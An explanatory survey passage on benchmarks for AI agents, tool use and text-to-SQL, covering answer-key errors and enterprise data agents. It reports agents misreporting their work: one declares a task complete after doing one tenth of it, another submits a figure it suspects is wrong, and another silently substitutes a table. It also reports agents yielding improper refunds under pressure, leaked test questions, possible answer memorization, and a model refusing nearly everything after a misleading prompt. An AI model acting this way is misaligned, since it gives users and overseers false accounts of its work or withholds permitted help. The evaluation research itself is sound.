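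GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2 percent of attempts at retail tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was just under 25 percent. It would have been about 2 percent if every task had been equally hard, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time. This is better for a developer than random failure, because someone can identify the difficult requests and send them to a person.

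Consistency can vary widely among small models. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the airline tasks, running each task five times. Qwen2.5-72B, using ordinary function calls, succeeded in 15.2 percent of attempts but solved only 2 percent of tasks all five times (its pass^5 score). The far smaller Qwen3-4B, which wrote out a thought before each action, succeeded in 32 percent of attempts and had a pass^5 of 26 percent.

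Saeidi and colleagues then sorted each model's failures by type and added only the helper agents that addressed its most common errors. One helper, for example, picks out the policy rules that apply to a request. The selected helpers raised the larger model's pass^5 to 18 percent, but the researchers chose them after studying failures on the benchmark's own tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

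### Valid calls with the wrong lamp in them

Yao and colleagues read 36 failed retail conversations with GPT-4o. In 55 percent of them, the agent used a wrong input value or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent didn't find the only matching lamp in stock.

In another 25 percent of failures, the agent made the wrong decision. For example, one customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows one exchange per order and tells the agent to collect all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, which made it impossible to exchange the other. Most of the remaining failures were requests that the agent only partly completed, such as correcting an address in one order when the customer wanted it corrected in all of them.

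In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined 39 other failed retail runs by the same model to find the first mistake in each from which the agent never recovered. In a third of the runs, the agent lacked information about what the customer wanted. In about a fifth it misread a function's output, and in another fifth it broke an instruction or departed from its plan. None of the 39 failed because of an invalid call, so constrained decoding, which guarantees that a call has valid form, wouldn't have prevented any of these failures.

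### Scores, and errors in the answer key

In 2024 GPT-4o scored highest on both parts of τ-bench, with 61.2 percent on retail tasks and 35.2 percent on airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored nearly as high on airline tasks, with 34.7 percent, but only 44.2 percent on retail.

Sierra has since released two successors. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), the customer also has tools, so the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through an action it can't perform itself. Models did much worse at this than when they controlled all the tools. *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, adds spoken conversations and tasks that require searching a company's internal documents.

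Current models do far better than GPT-4o did. According to Sierra's page for *τ-Voice*, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 complete about 85 percent of tasks in text conversations. The best voice agents completed 30 percent in August 2025 and 67 percent in April 2026. On the airline tasks alone, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in late October 2026 with 79.9 percent, according to what appears to be an unofficial copy of OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*. OpenRouter runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host models.

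These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because many of the tasks have changed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the original 50 airline tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

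The two averages imply that the models passed the flawed tasks five times in a row only about 1.6 percent of the time. Half of the benchmark was therefore close to impossible, however good the agent. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every model failed. That search was less likely to find errors that let a wrong answer pass, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

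Sierra has been repairing the benchmark. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a version of τ²-bench with more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks, and τ³-bench includes fixes from outside contributors. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, removed one agent's results because the agent's built-in examples included test questions, which can raise scores unfairly.

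Even a correct score doesn't show how an agent behaves under pressure. Kirgis and colleagues selected 13 valid tasks in which the customer pushes the agent to break the rules, and counted how often the agent gave an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. That difference would matter a great deal to an airline, because customers would quickly learn how to get the agent to break the rules.

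### One protocol for thousands of tools

The airline agent needs only 13 functions. An office assistant may need email, calendars, spreadsheets and a dozen other applications, each with its own API. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, in 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to connect every assistant to every application separately. Connecting ten assistants to 100 applications that way takes 1,000 connectors, while a common protocol reduces the number to 110, one for each assistant and each application.

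An MCP server is a small program that represents an application. When an assistant connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. The assistant's software passes this list to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. The calls work as before, but any assistant that supports the protocol can now use the application.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the format of tool descriptions but not their quality. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, collected MCP servers for 32 applications for their Toolathlon benchmark. Many of the open-source servers had bugs or lacked functions that the tasks required, so the team repaired some and wrote others from scratch.

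Together, the 32 servers offer 604 tools. If each description took roughly 400 tokens, as in *Beyond Perfect APIs*, they would fill about 240,000 tokens before the user's first message. The model could also choose the wrong tool, because it picks one by writing its name and could plausibly write the name of any tool with a similar description. Toolathlon has one server for Excel and another for Google Sheets, so "update the sheet" could refer to either. Amazon's engineers had the same difficulty when Alexa+ had to choose among groups of functions.

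One remedy is to let the model search for tools. It starts with a single search function and perhaps a few tools it needs all the time. If asked to refund an order, it might search for "refund", receive the three closest definitions and call one of them. This keeps the prompt short and leaves out most of the confusing alternatives. But searching adds a step and can miss the right tool if the developer described it as "reverse a charge".

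Finding tools is even harder when no catalogue lists them. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a browser, a code interpreter and other general tools, and left them to find anything more specialised online. One task is to forecast China's GDP for 2023, which requires finding the World Bank's data service, learning how to use it and writing a statistical model. GPT-5 had the highest average score, about 46 percent, though this average also includes tasks that mainly test searching or data analysis.

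Another remedy is to have the model write a program that calls the tools, as agents in AppWorld do. In one Toolathlon task, students have emailed their Python homework, and the agent has to run each file and enter a grade of 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If a student submitted twice, only the later version counts. With separate tool calls, every email and file passes through the model's context. A program can loop over the submissions, keep the latest from each student, and return only a list of grades. A mistake in the loop could affect the whole class, so it makes sense to print the grades and check them before entering any.

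*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find the cheapest way to reach a result when several tools lead to it at different prices. In its simulated travel-planning tasks, an agent can take small steps or use combined tools that perform several steps at once. In the simpler tasks, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence 95.5 percent of the time, and only 0.01 percent of its calls were invalid. When prices changed partway through, GPT-5 had to notice that its original plan was based on old prices, and it found the cheapest sequence only about 35 percent of the time.

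### Toolathlon and the missing 25 rows

Toolathlon's 108 tasks run in real software that already contains realistic data, such as a course with dozens of students. For each task, the agent gets all the tools on the servers useful for that task, which comes to 70 on average and at most 128 of the 604 total. After the agent finishes, a script written for that task checks the final state.

The instructions are short, and the agent has to find the missing details in the data. One instruction is to inspect a computer cluster for security problems and enter the results in the "Week3" sheet. It doesn't include a format, but the agent can find one in the sheets for the first two weeks.

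The first results, from autumn 2025, were low. The second column shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The last two columns show the share of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts and the share it completed all three times.

| Model | Per attempt | At least once in three | All three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 43.5% | 16.7% |
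| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 20.1% | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 21.3% | 2.8% |

These models are no longer current, but their errors are still informative. Li and colleagues distinguish calls to tools that don't exist from calls that fail when the software runs them. The best models rarely invented a tool name. All models made calls that failed, but models with more failed calls weren't clearly worse overall, possibly because the error messages showed them how the tool worked. However, a given model usually succeeded less often in runs with errors than in runs without them.

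Several failures involved no error message. Claude Sonnet 4 had to go through a software project's branches, find every developer's new tasks and add them to a table. It didn't open all the files, and the table had 91 rows instead of 116. Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse hit songs for each year of the 1940s. After 66 turns it had finished only 1940, but it wrote that the same steps would work for the other years and declared the task complete.

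These agents understood the request and used valid tools, but they stopped before covering every object the request applied to. Models had the same problem in SMH-Bench's largest home. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5 scored 29.0 percent at its high reasoning setting and 30.6 percent at the normal one, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Most models also did worse in runs that included a very long result, such as a whole web page or database listing. These made up between 15 and 35 percent of runs, depending on the model. Li and colleagues' software cut off such results at 100,000 characters and let the agent search the rest. Many of the tasks in these runs were logically simple, such as comparing prices, but the models got stuck trying to read everything.

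Toolathlon's fixed scripts at least give the same verdict every time, whereas some other MCP benchmarks have a language model judge the results. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same setup 23 times on one of these, LiveMCPBench, and got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. That spread is larger than most of the differences between models that people use such benchmarks to measure. Across four tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench, human experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of 496 cases. The paper also introduces a competing benchmark, which gave its team a reason to look for faults, but the repeated runs are strong evidence regardless.

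### From "the Pay button" to a point on the screen

Many apps have no API that an agent can use, so the agent has to operate the screen as a person would, by tapping, swiping and typing. OSWorld tests this on desktop computers and AndroidWorld on phones.

The agent receives a screenshot and the user's request. Its model has learned from many labelled screenshots where things are, and it writes the position of its next tap as numbers, much as RT-2 wrote a robot's arm movements. A common method gives both coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the screen. The software converts them to pixels:

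x in pixels = x / 1000 × screen width
y in pixels = y / 1000 × screen height

Suppose the model places the centre of a "Pay" button at (850, 930), where each coordinate runs from 0 to 1,000, and the phone's screen is 1,080 pixels wide and 2,400 high. The tap lands 918 pixels from the left edge and 2,232 from the top. The software sends the tap to the phone, takes a new screenshot and returns it to the model, which chooses the next action.

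Some agents choose from a list of the elements on the screen instead. The phone's operating system can often supply this list, with each element's label and boundaries. A program called OmniParser builds one from the screenshot. The model picks an element, and ordinary code calculates its centre. This works less well when an app draws its own buttons or doesn't label its icons.

A schema prevents far fewer errors when an agent taps a screen than when it calls an API, because every point on the screen is a valid place to tap. If a pop-up appears after the agent takes a screenshot, a tap meant for "Cancel" may hit "Buy now". Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier research in which pop-ups and tests that check whether a user is human held back web agents even as their other abilities improved.

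### What older people asked their phones to do

Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ElderBench*, found that locating the right spot on a screen was a very small part of the difficulty for one phone agent. They interviewed 28 people in China, aged 59 to 84, about what they would like an agent to do on their phones, and turned the answers into 249 tasks in 20 apps.

Fewer than one in five requests were clear and explicit. About 38 percent left out necessary information. Another 19 percent were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", and 13 percent referred to something without naming it, as in "Add this number to the blacklist".

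The agents carried out 130 of the tasks in live apps. The other 119 involved payments, private messages and similar risks, so the researchers compared the agent's actions with recordings of people doing the same task. These are the success rates in percent:

| Model | Live apps | Recorded tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0 | 27.7 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2 | 15.9 | 47.4 |
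| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5 | 20.2 | 45.4 |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8 | 31.1 | 41.4 |
| AutoGLM | 51.5 | 20.2 | 36.6 |

The scores on recorded tasks probably understate what the agents can do, because an agent is marked as failing if it takes a workable route that nobody recorded. In the live apps, each task had a limit of 25 steps and 120 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash averaged eight seconds per step, so it had time for only about 15 steps. The live scores also depend on a judge, Qwen3-VL-Flash, which comes from the same family as the first-place model. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 percent of AutoGLM's runs, but the researchers didn't report the same check for the other agents' runs.

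Zhan and colleagues then examined all 63 of AutoGLM's failures in the live apps:

| Main cause | Failures | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The user's intent, or the limits of what was possible | 36 (57.1%) | answers an indirect request as if it were a question |
| Planning and keeping track of the state | 21 (33.3%) | repeats a step, or continues after reaching the goal |
| Apps, accounts and permissions | 4 (6.4%) | assumes that an app is available |
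| Seeing or tapping | 2 (3.2%) | taps the wrong place |

The largest category combines two problems. An agent that treats "I can't hear it" as a request for information has misunderstood the user, while one that keeps looking for a setting the phone doesn't have may have understood the request. The table doesn't show how many failures were of each kind. AutoGLM's developers built it specifically to operate phones, so a general-purpose model might tap the wrong place more often.

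To separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the task, the researchers rewrote 100 of the requests as short, direct instructions. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61 and Qwen3-VL-Flash's from 23 to 46. AutoGLM's successes also rose from five to nine among the 18 requests that were already clear, so the rewriting may have added some guidance about what to do as well as making the requests clearer.

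The agents couldn't ask the user anything, because each task was a single request. Asking might have helped with some requests that left out information. But a phone's owner who says "I can't see it, make it bigger" has told the agent what is wrong, and someone looking at the same screen could probably work out what "it" is. AutoGLM also failed 39 of the 100 tasks when the instructions were direct.

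## Asking a company database questions in English

A manager who asks an assistant for last quarter's sales and gets the wrong number may never find out, unlike a customer whose agent books the wrong flight, who will notice sooner or later. The assistant is often the manager's only source for the number.

Companies keep many of their records in tables. Each row describes one thing, such as a customer or an order, and each column holds one kind of fact about it, such as a state or a date. A join combines two tables by matching a column they share. For example, matching customer numbers can link an order in one table to the customer's address in another. People and programs use a language called SQL to request this data, and text-to-SQL is the task of translating an ordinary question into SQL.

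### Three wrong ways to get 3

Suppose that in early December 2026 a sales manager asks, "How many active customers did we have in California last quarter?" A language model writes this query:

```
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.state = 'California'
  AND c.status = 'active'
  AND o.order_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30';
```

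The database joins each customer to their orders, keeps the rows that meet the three conditions and counts them. It reports no error and returns 3. The table below shows the invented data, with each customer's orders on one line.

| Customer | State | Status | Paid orders in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | CA | active | 12 August, 3 September |
| Ben | CA | active | 20 July |
| Cruz | CA | active | 9 October |
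| Dee | California | active | 5 August, 6 August, 7 September |
| Eve | CA | closed | 30 August |
| Fay | NV | active | 2 September |

The right answer is 4. The database stores the state as "CA", except for Dee, whose address somebody typed in by hand, so the query finds only her. The join produces one row per order, so the query counts her three times. The company's financial year begins on 1 February, so its last full quarter ran from August to October. The company calls a customer active if they paid for an order during the quarter, while the `status` column only shows whether the account is open today. Eve ordered in August and closed her account later, so she counts as active.

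Including "CA" raises the result to 6. Counting each customer once lowers it to 3 again. Switching to the fiscal quarter replaces Ben with Cruz, and the result is still 3. Only the company's definition of "active", which adds Eve, brings it to 4:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.state IN ('CA', 'California')
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-08-01'
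  AND o.order_date <  '2026-11-01';
```

If Dee's address had also said "CA", the first query would have returned zero, and the manager would probably have become suspicious. A plausible wrong number is worse because it is harder to notice, and it is also the more common failure with good models. In *AptMQL-Bench* (2026), which tests models on a database that stores documents instead of tables, about 98.5 percent of the queries from three Claude models ran without error. But Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three, got just 57 percent of the answers right when given only the question and the schema.

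### Finding the columns, the values and the definitions

Researchers call the search for the right tables and columns schema linking. A developer can put all the columns of a 30-column database in the prompt, but if there are thousands, the system has to select which ones to include. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) describes several methods. RESDSQL trains a separate model to rank tables and columns by relevance, and only the top ones reach the model that writes the query. DIN-SQL divides the task into four steps, starting with schema linking. Any such filter can discard a column that the query needs, and later steps can't recover it.

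The model also has to work out how the tables connect. A database can declare that `customer_id` in one table refers to `customer_id` in another, but many don't, so the model has to guess from the names. It also has to account for how many rows in one table can match a row in the other. If customers are joined to orders, a customer with three orders appears three times, which can inflate a count of customers.

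Matching "California" to "CA" is a separate problem, because the schema contains column names but not the values stored in them. Developers often add a few sample values to the prompt. An agent that can run queries can do better by listing every value in the `state` column, with its frequency, before writing the real query. This is a read action, like checking a shopping cart before ordering. AskData, a system from AT&T, does much of this work in advance by profiling the database and analyzing past queries.

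The system cannot learn from the data alone that a company's financial year starts in February. That fact may be in a finance manual or an analyst's old query, or someone may know it without having written it down. The system needs access to whichever source has it.

### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

The main benchmarks have become harder by adding these problems one after another. They mostly score a model by execution accuracy, which counts a query as correct if it returns the same results as a reference query written by a person.

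Spider, a 2018 benchmark from Yale, tests models on databases they haven't seen in training. Its databases are small and tidy, with an average of 27 columns. BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 questions on 95 databases. According to the project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, these databases keep the inconsistent formats of their original sources. Many questions come with a sentence of "evidence", such as a note that a certain loan requires the account type "OWNER". Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite BIRD's own comparison, in which this evidence raised GPT-4's score from 34.9 to 54.9 percent. It raised human experts' score by about as much, from 72.4 to 93.0 percent.

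*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved the test to databases like those companies use, including ones from Google Analytics and Salesforce. The 632 tasks involve several database systems, each with its own variant of SQL, and the reference queries are often more than 100 lines long. The table shows how one method, DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o, did on three benchmarks. Spider 2.0-Snow is a version with 547 questions, all on the Snowflake cloud database.

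| Benchmark | Columns per database | Words and symbols per reference query | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 27 | 19 | 86.6% |
| BIRD | 54 | 31 | 57.4% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 812 | 162 | 2.2% |

DAIL-SQL writes its query without looking at the database first. GPT-4o scored 13.0 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow when it worked as an agent that could explore the database and test its queries, and the stronger o1-preview scored 23.8 percent.

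Lei and colleagues examined 300 of the errors. About 28 percent involved the wrong tables or columns, and 8 percent involved joins. The largest share, 35.5 percent, were mistakes in the analysis itself, such as putting equal numbers of bike trips in each group when the question asked for groups by duration. Giving DAIL-SQL the manual pages for the necessary functions hardly changed its score, so unfamiliar syntax wasn't the main obstacle.

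Scores have since risen sharply. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 24 September 2026 the best results were 96.7 percent on Spider 2.0-Snow and 82.4 percent on BIRD.

Better models explain only part of this. An earlier version of the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* website has a top score of 90.3 percent and lists Claude Sonnet 4 three times. The model scored 25.8 percent with the benchmark creators' own plain agent, 38.4 percent with software from Chat2DB, and 61.4 percent with software from the delivery company Meituan. A buyer who compares products only by their models would miss most of that difference.

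### What the answer keys got wrong

The scores are accurate only if the reference queries are right. Jin and Zhu (2026) checked them in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries against each database and flagged suspicious examples, and two people independently reviewed each one. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions from a BIRD subset (52.8 percent) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had published reference queries (62.8 percent).

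Many of the mistakes resemble those in the California query. In four Spider 2.0 examples, a join or a similar operation multiplied the rows and the annotators forgot to remove the duplicates. In four others, the annotators asked for everything up to an end date, but the database treated that date as midnight at the start of the day, so the query left out nearly all of the last day. One BIRD annotator took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, which leaves out kindergarten.

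Another BIRD query searched for the slowest lap in a motor race by sorting the times as text, so an eleven-minute lap would count as faster than a two-minute lap. The data contained no lap that long, and the faulty query happened to return the right driver. Jin and Zhu added such a lap to the database to expose the mistake.

The researchers then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and tested 16 systems again. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62 to 81 percent, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The ranking on the original questions therefore poorly predicted the ranking on the corrected ones. For the average system, 24 verdicts changed, 16 from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. This is fewer than the 48 corrected questions, partly because the audit also counts ambiguous questions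 as errors.

The 96.7 percent score on Spider 2.0-Snow is harder to interpret. A system can agree with the answer key that often only if the key is now mostly right or the system has learned its mistakes. Both may be true. The maintainers revised the reference queries in October 2025, and Jin and Zhu audited an earlier version. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) explains that the maintainers have also kept changing the evaluation because many questions turned out to have several valid answers. But XLANG Lab published the expected answers to all the questions in December 2024 so that developers could test their own systems. Developers can also use those answers to tune a system until it matches them.

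*LuthorSQL* (2026) looks for signs that models have memorized BIRD's answers. About 21 percent of the queries from Anthropic's Opus matched the text of the reference query exactly. On 83 questions whose correct result changed in BIRD's 2025 answer-key revision, Opus, helped by suggestions from a smaller model, matched the old result 39 times and the new one 26 times. That difference could be due to chance, but these results are still a good reason for a company to test a system on its own questions before trusting a leaderboard.

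BIRD's human score of 93 percent is also puzzling. If around half of the reference answers contain errors, people who agree with 93 percent of them must share many of the annotators' assumptions. But the human score comes from a separate, hidden set of questions, which may contain fewer errors.

### Private rules and simulated businesses

Spider 2.0 relies largely on public data, which may have appeared in tutorials that models were trained on. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 questions built from the real logs of a company's finance, treasury, personnel and other departments. Nearly all require knowing an internal rule, such as how the company defines a fiscal year or assigns costs to products. The best system was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table compares it with experts, who answered a sample of 212 questions.

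| Information supplied | Claude Code, all questions | Claude Code, sample | Experts, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Plus the department's document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Plus only the relevant rules | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Claude Code failed nearly four fifths of the questions even when it had only the relevant rules, so most of its trouble must come from turning a rule into a query. Liao and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to finding the right passage in a long document, but the documents average only about 3,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the department, which is short for any current model. The experts' low score with the full documents suggests that the documents were unclear even to people who knew the field.

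Argo-Bench avoids faulty answer keys by simulating the whole business. Tomitsuka and colleagues at TextQL, a company that makes data agents, built a simulated food-delivery platform in New York with 81 million orders and exported its records to 235 tables. The simulator records what happened to every order, so nobody has to write reference answers by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models tested in September 2026, solving 34.8 percent of the 210 tasks. Many of the tasks, such as forecasting demand or banning fraudulent accounts, involve much more than finding a number, so the score isn't comparable with those on BIRD or Spider 2.0.

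One failure closely resembles the mistake about "active". The models had to determine whether discounts had paid off among members and non-members. Members whose card is declined keep their benefits for seven days and then lose them, but their contract remains listed for weeks. Twenty-four of the failed attempts used the contract dates to determine who was a member, and seven of these got every other figure right to within a few dollars. The successful models reconstructed membership from billing records and checked it against orders on which the customer had received a benefit.

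In another task, the models had to count the location reports sent by couriers' phones. Idle phones report every half hour, but the data warehouse keeps only the hourly reports. In 46 of 47 completed attempts, the model got all 12 monthly totals wrong. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the records might be incomplete but submitted its answer anyway.

### When the question is the problem

Some questions have no correct query. For example, a user may ask about the "person with id 5" in a film database that has actors and customers but no table of persons. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model that chooses actors in this case without telling the user. They took 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD and introduced a flaw into each, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a request for data that the database doesn't hold. They then gave 16 models the flawed and original versions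 with three prompts. The first prompt had no warning, the second said that the question might have errors, and the third said that it did. The table gives results in percent for the three prompts in that order.

| Model | Flaws noticed | Original questions for which it wrote SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2 / 67.3 / 85.3 | 98.4 / 96.9 / 78.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7 / 71.7 / 93.2 | 100 / 95.5 / 35.2 |
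| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.2 / 70.6 / 92.3 | 100 / 99.5 / 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5 / 72.3 / 96.8 | 99.2 / 73.7 / 0.4 |

Without a warning, even the best model missed half of the flaws. A mild warning helped every model in the table and had almost no downside for Gemini. The third prompt, which said that every question was flawed, made Qwen refuse nearly everything. Since no sensible developer would write that prompt, the result mainly shows how easily a false statement in the instructions can mislead a model.

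A short exchange with the user is enough to resolve many flawed questions. Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, test such exchanges with 600 tasks in which a language model plays the user. They make the first request ambiguous, remove entries from the company's knowledge base and add a follow-up that depends on the first request. In one example, the meaning of "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, which depends on two other measures. The entry for AVS is missing, so the system has to ask what AVS means. Some tasks require the system to change the data as well as read it.

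GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, completed 17.0 percent of the tasks when it could decide when to query the database and when to ask the user, and 8.7 percent in a more rigid conversation format. The tasks contain an average of 3.9 ambiguities, and one wrong guess can make the query wrong. A manager's question about active customers in California also contains two or three such ambiguities.

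### How OpenAI's data agent finds the right table

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, January 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI built for its own employees. More than 3,500 people use the company's data platform, which holds about 70,000 datasets. One person on the platform complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differed, since some included logged-out users and others didn't. At the time, the agent ran on GPT-5.2, and employees could reach it through Slack, a web page or their programming tools. VentureBeat reported that two engineers built it in three months.

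The agent draws on six kinds of information, which Xu and colleagues call layers of context. The right-hand column applies them to the California question.

| Source | What it contributes | Possible use for the California question |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and past queries | column types, and which tables people usually join | analysts join `customers` to `orders` and count each customer once |
| Descriptions by experts | meanings and known pitfalls | `status` refers to the account today |
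| The code that produces each table | what a row represents, what the table leaves out, how often it updates | `orders` contains only paid orders |
| Slack, Google Docs and Notion | definitions, launches, incidents | the definition of "active" and the fiscal calendar |
| Memory | corrections from earlier conversations | include "California" as well as "CA" |
| Live queries | the current contents of a table | a list of the values in `state` |

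OpenAI particularly emphasizes the third source. Two tables can have nearly identical columns even though one includes only traffic from ChatGPT itself. This difference is visible in the code that fills the tables but not in their schemas. Codex, the company's coding agent, reads that code, writes a description of each table, and updates the descriptions automatically.

Once a day, a program combines the first three sources into one description per table. The agent then retrieves the few descriptions closest in meaning to a question. This is schema linking on a very large scale, using much more information than column names.

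Company documents help an agent answer questions when the tables alone would be misleading. When an employee asked why the use of connectors had dropped in December, the agent found that a logging fault since 13 November had caused an undercount. A query alone would have shown what looked like a real decline.

Memory stores facts that are hard to find elsewhere, such as the exact text that identifies a particular experiment. When the agent learns such a fact, it offers to save it for one user or for everybody. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a question about daily users of image generation took 1 minute 22 seconds with memory, while an attempt without memory was still running after more than 22 minutes. A mistaken correction saved for everybody could affect other people's answers, though users can edit what the agent has saved.

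The agent asks for clarification when a request is unclear. If nobody replies, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question without dates. A default for "last quarter" could easily cover the wrong three months, so it matters that the agent lists its assumptions and links to the query results. It can read only the tables the person asking has permission to see.

OpenAI tests the agent on a set of important questions, each with a hand-written reference query. Software runs both queries, and a model compares the SQL and the results, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. The tests run continually during development, so the team can see when a change makes the agent worse. BIRD uses the same design, and OpenAI's reference queries could contain the same kinds of errors as BIRD's. But OpenAI can ask the people who own a table what it means, which BIRD's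 annotators often couldn't do.

The account explains how the agent works but gives no accuracy figures. Some of its practical lessons match those from Alexa+. Too many overlapping tools confused the agent, and detailed instructions on how to proceed made the results worse. By the time of a later interview with Tang, ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, there were 90,000 tables, and the software around the model was still deliberately simple. Tang credits the company's well-organised data, which many companies that might want to copy the agent don't have.

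### Defining "active customer" once

A company can also have people decide in advance what its terms mean. A semantic layer, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines it, is a formal mapping between business concepts and the tables beneath them. For each term it contains a description that the model can read and an expression that the software uses, as in the sample that *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) prints. A simplified entry for the California question might look like this:

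```
metric:       active_customers
description:  customers who paid for an order in the period
expression:   COUNT(DISTINCT orders.customer_id)
group by:     customer_state, fiscal_quarter
```

The model now has to choose `active_customers`, the state and the quarter. Ordinary software then writes the SQL, with the same joins every time. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a system in which the model selects from a finite set of options and can't name a table or column. Similarly, the model in Pangu only ranked programs that were already valid.

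The disadvantage of a semantic layer is that it can't answer every question. dbt Labs, which sells one, compared it with direct text-to-SQL on 11 questions about an insurance company. Three of them need joins that the layer can't express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*. *Bounded Semantic Planning* reports the results as 72.7 percent for the semantic layer and 64.5 percent for direct SQL. The semantic layer's score is 8 out of 11, so it answered all the questions it covers and missed the other three. TextQL points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70 percent of the time on those three when it wrote its own SQL.

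dbt Labs then added definitions that covered the missing joins. With these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.2 percent through the semantic layer and 90.0 percent with direct SQL, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 100 and 84.1 percent, as Rumiantsau and Fokeev report. This shows how well a semantic layer can work when somebody has prepared it for the right questions. With only 11 questions, known in advance, that is much easier than it would be in a real company.

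Ganz and Perigaud, who ran the comparison for dbt Labs, consider the type of failure more important than the scores (*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, 2026). When the semantic layer fails, it usually reports that it can't answer, while direct SQL usually returns a wrong number presented as correct. For a figure in a report to investors, no answer is clearly better than a wrong one. For an analyst exploring why sales fell in one city, an approximate query they can inspect may be more useful than no answer.

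A cheaper option is to write the definitions down and give them to the model. Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for the semantic-layer company Cube, gave three models 100 questions about a retail dataset. The models answered 45.5 to 50.5 percent correctly without help, and 67.7 to 68.7 percent with a four-kilobyte document describing the dataset's measures and conventions. This result is a reason to spend an afternoon writing such a document before paying for a better model. The paper presents it as evidence for semantic layers, but the models still wrote all the SQL themselves, and nearly a third of their answers were wrong even with the document.

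The two approaches can work together. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) notes that predefined measures cover only what somebody anticipated, while written descriptions can help with any question in the same area. An assistant could use the official measure when one exists and otherwise write its own query, clearly labelled as unofficial. Home Assistant handles voice commands similarly, trying its fixed list first. If the company later decides that a refunded order doesn't make a customer active, somebody has to change only one official definition, whereas an agent that learns from past queries may keep copying the old rule.

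## Text adventures run by a language model

In a game that a language model makes up as it goes along, there may be no fact about what lies behind a door until a player opens it. A company's sales records, by contrast, exist before anyone asks about them, so a question about active customers has a right answer even if the model gets it wrong.

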